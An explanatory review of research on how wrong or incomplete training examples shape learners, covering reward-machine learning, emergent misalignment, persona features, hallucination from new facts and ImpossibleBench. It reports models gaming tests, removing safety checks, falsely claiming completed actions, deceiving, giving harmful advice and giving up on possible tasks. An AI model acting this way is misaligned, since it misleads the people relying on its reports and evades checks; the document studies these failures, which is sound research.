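Frazier and colleagues also tested the model on plot summaries from science-fiction series and from a 1920s handbook for writers. They asked five people to label each item, then discarded 345 of 900 handbook items and 355 of 800 science-fiction items because the labellers disagreed too much. This made the labels more reliable but also removed the cases in which people's norms differ, so the results apply mainly to behaviour that people find easy to judge. The researchers note that the comic strip represents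 American values.

A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), used a classifier of this kind to influence agents' behavior in three text-based games with different conflicts between completing the task and behaving well. The judgment about norms stayed separate from the task reward, so a designer did not have to write new stories for each game.

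This could make some omissions less harmful. If the classifier has learned that taking things without paying is wrong, the pharmacy stories no longer need to mention payment. However, the classifier that Frazier and colleagues trained judges one sentence at a time. It would probably label "he takes the medicine without paying" as bad, but "he leaves the shop with the medicine" sounds harmless, even if he has not paid. Leaving a detail out of an action's description can therefore mislead the classifier, just as leaving one out of a story misleads Quixote.

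### When a learner can leave an example unexplained

Quixote's trajectory tree includes every plot that survives the cleaning and matching, so any remaining error becomes part of the reward. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents Prob-IRM, a method that can treat some examples as mistaken. It learns a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task. Events move the agent from one stage to another, and some moves bring a reward. In one test task, the agent has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. Like the trajectory tree, a reward machine tracks progress, but it does not need a separate path for every possible order of events.

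The examples are records of the agent's own attempts rather than stories, and the errors come from sensors that miss events or report events that did not happen. The learner looks for the reward machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples that it does not fit

The learner must fit every example that has an infinite penalty, but it can ignore one with a finite penalty if fitting it would make the machine too complicated.

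The same principle could apply to stories. Suppose a learner has 100 pharmacy stories, and the penalty is 1 for each story it leaves unexplained and 6 for adding a new branch to the machine. In three stories, the customer receives the tablets before showing the prescription. Leaving those three unexplained adds a penalty of only 3, so the learner doesn't add a branch. If ten stories had this order, adding a branch would carry the smaller penalty, and the machine would allow both orders.

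The score doesn't account for why an example is rare. If three customers used a side entrance for wheelchairs, the learner would ignore their stories too. If 97 of the 100 authors left out payment, it would ignore the three who mentioned it. Penalties therefore help with random errors but can make a systematic omission worse.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the method goes wrong without any sensor errors. The agent can complete a task by visiting either of two places, and half of its records show each one. The penalties for ignoring records add up to 10, so ignoring one place adds 5 to the total the learner minimizes, while an extra branch to cover both places would add 6. The learned machine therefore rewards the agent for visiting one place but not for an equally good visit to the other.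 Larger penalties would solve this but make the learner fit more of the errors. In the experiments, very small penalties led to machines too simple to solve the task reliably.

The learner has to estimate how likely each record is to be true in order to set the penalties. Suppose that a sensor is right 99 per cent of the time and that 2 of the 108 squares in a simulated office have a coffee machine. When the sensor reports a coffee machine, there is only about a 65 per cent chance that one is there, because the other 106 squares also produce false alarms. Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to generate ten possible versions of each record. The penalty for ignoring a version is larger if that version comes up often, so the learner is less likely to ignore it.

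This worked well on short tasks. In the simulated office, with one or two unreliable sensors, the agents generally did about as well as agents given a correct, hand-built machine. This held even when only 80 per cent of the uncertain detections were right, although there were some failures on the hardest task at that level. A method that assumed perfect sensors did well without noise but much worse with it.

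Length was a more serious obstacle. When observations were 80 per cent accurate, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four and did far worse with five. If each observation had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, 51 per cent of records of three visits would contain no errors, but only 33 per cent of records of five visits. A story with a dozen events would be even harder to learn from if each event had a similar chance of being wrong.

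Parac and colleagues also compared their use of probabilities with a fixed cut-off, similar to Quixote's similarity threshold. When the sensors were 80 per cent reliable, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing. Keeping the probabilities avoided having to choose a cut-off. Quixote gives less reward for weaker matches, but only after its threshold has removed some events.

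An agent that has found one good route keeps using it, and records of other routes can become so rare that the learner may treat them as errors. To protect this rare but valid behaviour, the researchers generated extra examples from the machine that the agent had learned earlier. The extra examples made learning substantially faster in one of the harder tasks. However, they can preserve only what an earlier machine contained, so they would not restore a step that no machine had learned.

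The agent in Prob-IRM also has the advantage of knowing for certain whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, so it can check its reward machine against these outcomes. A learner reading stories usually lacks this information. If a set of pharmacy stories leaves out payment, for example, the learner has no recorded outcomes to show that an unpaid visit is a failure.

Even with reliable outcomes, the method can omit a step that the environment makes unavoidable. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after visiting the coffee machine, so the shortest reward machine that fits the records mentions only the office. In a pharmacy with a gate that opens after payment, the learned machine would leave out payment for the same reason. A robot using that machine would still pay to get through the gate, but it would have no reason to pay in a shop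 without one. Parac and colleagues suggest adding negative examples, which are sequences that the learned machine would accept but the environment cannot produce, such as reaching the office without visiting the coffee machine.

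## Training language models on wrong or incomplete answers

A language model is trained on text about pharmacies and most other things before anyone fine-tunes it on examples, whereas Quixote learned about pharmacies only from its stories and its own trials. The effect of a flaw in the fine-tuning examples therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned. To measure how much flaws matter, researchers damage training examples on purpose and compare the resulting model with one trained on intact examples.

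### Wrong numbers and missing steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on both correct and flawed mathematics solutions. (The first author is Dacheng Li, not the Li who built Scheherazade.) They collected 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. They fine-tuned an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these solutions and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. They trained other copies of the chat model on damaged solutions, or on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

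| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

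The published table gives the original model's average as 56.7 per cent, but its four scores average 54.2.

A model can learn from solutions in which most of the digits are random, because the errors are independent and the correct digit remains the most common. With 70 per cent of digits replaced, the right digit still appears 37 per cent of the time, since a random replacement is sometimes right by chance, while each wrong digit appears only 7 per cent of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the examples contain no arithmetic.

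Missing steps did more damage. Li and colleagues deleted steps only from the exploratory reasoning and kept the final worked solution intact. The model trained with all the exploratory reasoning deleted saw thousands of correct solutions but still scored lower than before training. They conclude that examples need to show how to handle mistakes and dead ends.

Deletion also shortens the examples, which could reduce accuracy on its own. Replacing steps with steps from other problems keeps the length roughly the same, yet it did more harm than deletion. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the style of careful reasoning but not its purpose. More than 92 per cent of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

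The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Removing 20 per cent of the sentences containing words like "wait" lowered the average by 4.0 points, while removing 50 per cent lowered it by only 0.4. The 3.2-point drop from wrong answers is therefore uncertain, but the drops of 10 points or more are less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers picked steps and digits at random, so their results show that a language model can tolerate a lot of random error in the details, but not whether it can tolerate mistakes that authors share.

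### How many answers have to be right

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of correct answers instead. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law. Each wrong answer replaced a right one, so the total stayed the same. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field. The table gives the percentage graded as poor or dangerous when the wrong training answers were obviously wrong.

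| Correct training answers | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 25% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half of the training answers must be correct for a model to recover good performance in its field. Performance improves steeply up to that point, but about one in ten of the model's answers was still poor or dangerous there, so half is not a safe threshold.

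When half the training answers were wrong, only about a tenth of the models' test answers were wrong. GPT-4o's existing knowledge probably helped keep errors down. During testing, the model also chose the most likely word at each step, which works somewhat like a majority vote. A chatbot that picks words at random, weighted by their probability, might repeat more of the mistakes in its training.

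The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of error, calling the effect of 10 to 25 per cent wrong answers insignificant in one place and describing a dramatic drop in another. The counts of poor and dangerous answers support the milder description. But even when 90 per cent of the examples were correct, the share of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 per cent in finance and from 78 to 9 per cent in law.

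The remaining errors may not have caused that fall. Ouyang and colleagues never trained a model on entirely correct examples, and used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their "100 per cent correct" case. If the correct examples were short and plain, training on them alone could have made excellent answers rarer. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of an error rate of a few per cent, which is what many developers would most like to know.

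The models also answered questions unrelated to their training. When 90 per cent of the finance answers used in training were wrong, 22.5 per cent of the replies were harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9 per cent if they were subtle. When at least half of the training answers were correct, no replies were harmful. The published figures for health are identical to those for finance in every row, so one set is probably a copying error. The coding models gave no harmful replies at any error rate.

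### Bad examples that affect unrelated answers

The harmful replies to unrelated questions are an instance of emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

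To measure this, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how well the answer fits human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes most gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out how much the result depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

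Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced stronger effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions on other subjects to test models trained on the same three topics, and found misalignment rates of 26.8 per cent for medicine, 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sports.

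The behaviour appears across many topics, but more often in some than in others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice raised the share of misaligned answers from the model OLMo 3 7B from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. The model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which most resembled its training, and less often to questions about its worldview or everyday relationships.

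*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that small models do not reliably develop it. The results above for 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter models conflict with that suggestion. The studies used different training data and methods, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) stresses that a reported rate depends on both, as well as on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models learned their training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem.

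### Whether the apparent reason matters

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical insecure code, but had the user request it for a security course. This changed the apparent reason for writing the code, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it. As a different control, Wang and colleagues trained models on correct answers in each field, and these models did not become misaligned either.

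*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original version. Adding the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" also brought back a small amount of broad misalignment, although it did not have this effect on the model before training.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4.1. After training on the educational examples, the model behaved well on ordinary questions but gave a significant number of misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from its training. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. The educational context had therefore partly hidden the problem, which the original test could not detect because it did not include such cues.

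Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of how the first training step changed the probability of fixed misaligned answers. Plain insecure code raised that probability more than educational code did in 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions, but the average difference was small. The evidence that apparent intent matters is therefore fairly strong for GPT-4o but weak for this smaller model.

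### Strengthening a character the model already has

The leading explanation is that training strengthens a character, or persona, that the model already contains. Language models learn to continue text by all sorts of people, including villains, con artists and satirists. If the new examples look like the work of a reckless adviser, the model can fit them by acting more like a reckless adviser in general, which includes giving bad answers on other topics.

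A calculation with invented figures shows why consistency would matter. Suppose a model treats its examples as the work of either a careful author, who gives bad advice 1 per cent of the time, or a reckless one, who does so 90 per cent of the time. It initially assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the reckless author. That probability rises to 48 per cent after one piece of bad advice and to almost 99 per cent after two in a row.

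But if only ten of 100 answers are bad, the 90 good ones make the careful author far more likely. With these figures, the other author becomes more likely once about a third of the answers are bad. Training does not literally perform this calculation, and a real model could represent many more than two authors, including well-meaning people who often make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some with a recognisable meaning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active in misaligned models and tested the effect of strengthening each one. The feature with the greatest effect, which they named the toxic persona, was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and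 weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad examples.

They also trained reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, by rewarding them for bad advice. These models became misaligned too, and some of their written thoughts mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a number and contains no examples of malicious writing, this suggests that the models drew on something they had already learned.

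A single evil character probably doesn't fully explain the behavior. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm and satire. These features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and those models also gave more absurd answers. Someone who tells everyone never to see a doctor may sound more like a comedian than a criminal, so the models may have learned to imitate a comedian.

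Nadaf also tested the idea before any training on bad answers. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless in one pass and carefully cautious in the other. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Much of the difference was the same across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports.

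When Nadaf removed this pattern of activity throughout training on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These are large effects, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour at all. The experiment therefore cannot show that the persona causes narrow bad behaviour to generalise. It also used only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so Nadaf could not tell when the persona first formed.

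A competing explanation, which doesn't involve a persona, is that training changes a model in whatever directions reduce the loss, and some of those directions may happen to affect unrelated answers. Nadaf found that the first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. This result is hard to explain with a persona and fits the competing explanation better.

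He also spread the same number of bad examples over four subjects, and broad misalignment increased by more than a simple combination of the separate effects would predict. This favours the persona explanation, because bad advice on many subjects is better evidence of a reckless author than bad advice on one.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice on one subject and nothing else, but only if the training adds an extra penalty. The broad solution was more stable and efficient, which helps to explain why the behaviour spreads but is compatible with either account.

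### Deliberately bad examples and ordinary mistakes

The datasets in these experiments are mostly machine-written and deliberately bad. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), language models wrote the bad advice that Turner and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 6,000 questions in each field, then for wrong answers. Human mistakes are usually scattered among correct answers, and the people who make them mean well. Emergent misalignment experiments therefore do not measure the effect of ordinary human error.

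Mixing good and bad answers makes the data somewhat more realistic. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 answers and found mild misalignment when 25 per cent of health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75 per cent of the data to have this effect. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 per cent bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared. Ouyang and colleagues saw no harmful replies once half of the answers were correct, but they took only the most likely answer to each question, so they could have missed behaviour that appears occasionally.

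Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide more direct evidence that consistency matters. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A language model without access to the results rated how coherently and deliberately each dataset pushed towards each failure, as opposed to containing scattered noise. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that later appeared. But Chen and colleagues wrote most of the flawed datasets to produce particular failures, so the finding concerns differences among artificial flaws. They also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model behaves in conversation.

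Wang and colleagues also trained models on real human mistakes. One dataset contained 6,000 functions from public software that had security weaknesses, and a second contained 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. A third contained 1,876 general questions and answers with other faults, such as references to a graph that the model could not see. For comparison, they used secure functions, good mathematics answers and ordinary questions.

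Some of the models gave many misaligned answers, but these were also incoherent. The models that remained reasonably coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on. The flawed datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the sound ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active in any of these models.

Even harmless human data could produce strange answers. A model trained on ordinary Python functions advised someone whose neighbour was trespassing to ask politely, put up a sign and then urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. About 2 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned and 8 per cent as incoherent.

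Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was unfamiliar writing, not the mistakes in it. When they had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the wording of four datasets, models trained on the reworded data were less incoherent and less misaligned, although many changes were hard to notice. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who traced unintended behaviour in leading models to training data that mixed formats and styles.

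The human-data experiment is limited because models became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so a model that passed the coherence test may have learned little from its examples. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially data that is more clearly malicious. A model can also learn an ordinary mistake, such as leaving out payment, and still be polite and helpful about everything else.

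### Students and weaker supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model that learns from a weaker one has to copy its mistakes. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. When they adjusted the training to favour GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

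As with human authors, a supervisor's consistent mistakes are harder to overcome than scattered ones. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and always takes sarcastic praise literally. A student that recognises sarcasm better than the supervisor can use that ability to copy the mistake, matching every label by calling sarcastic reviews positive.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found that a weakness in supervision can affect other behaviour too. They compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family, both trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One copy's grader could not detect tampering with the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80 per cent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

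Neither copy gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But the copy that had learned to cheat claimed more often to have answers that required tools it did not have, and it more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Wang and colleagues warn that a strong model trained by a weak supervisor may generalise such behaviour to tasks that people cannot check.

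## Examples and tasks that the learner cannot carry out

Training on human-written examples can teach a language model to make statements without the knowledge or actions behind them. A person who walks past a pharmacy every day can truthfully write that it closes at six, but a model trained on her sentence may know nothing about the shop. The model might memorise the closing time, or it can lower its loss on many such sentences by giving a plausible time whenever somebody asks about a shop. In the same way, it can learn to write "I rang the pharmacist to check" even though it has no telephone.

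An agent can also learn to make similar false claims from rewards, without any example to copy. If a task is impossible but a faked result can still pass the automatic check, the agent gets more reward for appearing to succeed than for reporting the problem. Correcting the examples would not help in that case, because the problem is in the task and its check.

### Training on facts that are new to the model

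Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

The researchers first tested which factual questions the model could already answer. They posed each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, and collected 17 of the model's answers for each set. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the other facts by how reliably the model's most likely answer was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of examples from each class and tested them on questions outside the training set.

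| Facts in the training examples | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after 50 passes | Best-known facts, best stopping point | Best-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

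After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong, even though all the training answers were true. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing them from a mixed training set made almost no difference at that point, but clearly helped when training ran for 50 passes.

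Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model learned. Learning unknown facts equal in number to a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. The pattern was the same but weaker for kinds of question that never appeared in training.

The model scored highest when it was trained on facts that it sometimes got right, rather than on the easiest facts. A developer who kept only the easiest, safest examples would therefore lose some accuracy.

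### Making things up or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowing the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models but favoured a different explanation. Early in training, their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, correctly answered 93 per cent of a set of familiar questions. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts, but did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

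To find the cause, researchers taught the model which countries 10,000 invented places belonged to. The places fell into four groups. One group had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Another had random codes for names, and the names in the other two were between these extremes. The model got the same amount of practice in stating facts it had not known with every group, so a general habit of answering without knowledge should have done similar damage in all four.

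| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Like real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names and stayed at 4 or below for codes. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. A model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Codes don't resemble city names, so learning them has little effect on the model's answers about real cities.

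This is good evidence that forgetting caused the errors in these tests. It does not rule out a learned habit of making things up, because the tests used only questions that the model could answer before training, not ones it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence on that second kind of question from Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training examples.

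Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the distribution of new facts also matters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught the model the facts for 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as university, concerned people the model had not been taught about, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. A small number of unknown facts did much more harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. A collection of human-written answers could therefore reduce accuracy on one specialist topic even if the model has already learned nearly all the other facts in the collection.

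Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat an author's statement without teaching it to use that statement. Kaplan and colleagues found that their model learned about 95 per cent of the new facts, but they measured this with the questions used in training. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80 per cent on questions similar to the training data, but zero on both new entities with uncommon names and questions that required advanced reasoning.

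### Protecting what the model already knows

Developers can avoid much of the forgetting without identifying every unfamiliar fact in the examples. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the model's attention layers, the parts that determine how words in a text affect one another. The model learned to answer in the required format, learned only 1 per cent of the new facts, and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the familiar ones. This suits developers who want to teach a style and do not need the model to learn the facts in the examples.

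For a developer who does want the new facts, they recommend self-distillation. Training minimises

L = L(task) + λ L(drift)

where the first term is the usual loss on the examples. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a copy saved early in training, and λ sets its weight. This reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, the fall was 7.4 points with normal training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only updates.

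Dang and colleagues found that the order of the examples can also help. They trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up the last 20 per cent of the training data. This model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together.

### Replacing an answer with "I don't know"

None of these methods teaches a model to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues tried to teach this using a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model. They changed the answers to those questions to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained on the changed answers answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0 per cent right.

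Across all the questions, retraining reduced the model's share of wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent, but also reduced its share of right answers from 43 to 36 per cent. The retrained model therefore declined some questions that it could have answered. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, since a pharmacist would probably accept it and a quiz contestant would not.

The right label also depends on the model. PaLM 2-S did not know 36 per cent of the facts in the full collection, but a larger model might know many of them, and labelling those "I don't know" would then teach it to withhold knowledge. Someone writing an example cannot judge in advance what a given model knows, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

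### Claims about actions that never happened

False claims about actions are harder to trace to a cause. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety tests, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had finished tasks when it had not, or invented past experiences. Transluce, an AI research organisation, also drew attention to such claims in 2025. These observations of a finished model do not show which part of its training was responsible.

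One possible cause is imitation of human-written text. In one user's account, o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. The claim did not make the answer more attractive, since most users would prefer a faster reader, but a person given the same job might well have said it truthfully. Such remarks are common in human-written text, and the audit of chatbot training material described earlier found many lines that no machine could truthfully say.

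According to OpenAI, another cause is that a model may learn during reinforcement learning to bluff or trick an unreliable grader, because attempts that appear successful earn a high reward. This explanation fits false claims of task completion better than made-up accounts of a weekend.

Halstead and Westover examined a related model, o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have carried out requests it could not fulfil. They argue that these were not simple factual mistakes, because the model's written reasoning often showed an intention to deceive. They suggest that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, could cause this behaviour, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. The explanations are compatible, and different false claims may have different causes.

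### When only a faked result can pass

Suppose a coding task is impossible, a faked solution has a 30 per cent chance of passing the tests, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. Faking then earns 0.3 on average, while honestly reporting that the task is impossible earns 0. Training therefore favours faking, even though most faked solutions fail the tests.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how trained models behave when given impossible tasks. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and made the tests contradict the written request, either by altering a single expected result or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the request, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any solution that passed had therefore broken the instructions, so they counted it as cheating.

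GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and o3 on 49 per cent. GPT-5's rate rose to 76 per cent when only one expected result was wrong, perhaps because a single wrong result is harder to notice than an open contradiction. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong result, GPT-5 cheated 2.9 per cent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

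On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under loose instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest, but o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strictest instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the attempt by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Some of the cheating therefore seems to depend on whether a model has an acceptable way to stop.

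These rates are for models released in 2025. They show what behaviour could earn a reward if a developer trained on such tasks without noticing the conflict, but not how the models acquired that behaviour.

Removing impossible tasks before training would take away that reward. Zhong and colleagues' quality control suggests finding some of them by running a solution known to be correct and flagging the task if it fails. This check would miss most of the faults in the SWE-bench audits described earlier, because the tests there accept the original programmer's fix but reject other correct ones. Removing every impossible task also leaves a model with no practice at recognising one.

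### Rewarding an honest report of failure

OpenAI deliberately trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on some impossible tasks. It gave the model coding tasks with insurmountable obstacles, such as missing network access. It disabled tools that a question required, or made them return errors. It also removed essential material from requests, for instance by asking about an image that was not there. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

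OpenAI then compared the finished model with o3. It counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive answers, missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 53% | 44% |

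GPT-5 improved most over o3 in situations very like those used in training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that lack an answer or rest on a false premise, and GPT-5 still failed to decline almost half of them. The two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a copy of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those tasks. In a sample representative of ordinary use, an automatic monitor flagged 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8 per cent of o3's.

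OpenAI has continued to measure deception in later models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a section on it for GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the original tests and adds tests for two behaviours that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1, including asking for unnecessary confirmation. Comparing rates across reports requires care because they depend on the grading rule. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a switch, made after the system card came out, to a stricter definition of deception for an impossible coding task.

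A reward for admitting failure can also teach a model to give up too easily. Suppose that an honest report earns 1 if the task is impossible and 0 if it is not. Let s be the agent's chance of solving the task if it is possible, and g the chance that a fake passes if it is not. Reporting earns more than trying when the probability that the task is impossible exceeds

s / (1 + s − g)

With g at 0.3, an agent that solves 90 per cent of possible tasks should report a task as impossible only if it thinks the chance of that is above 56 per cent. For an agent that solves only 30 per cent of possible tasks, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. The weaker agent would therefore give up on many hard tasks that are probably possible. The deception tests cannot detect this, because a model that declined every task would get a perfect score on them.

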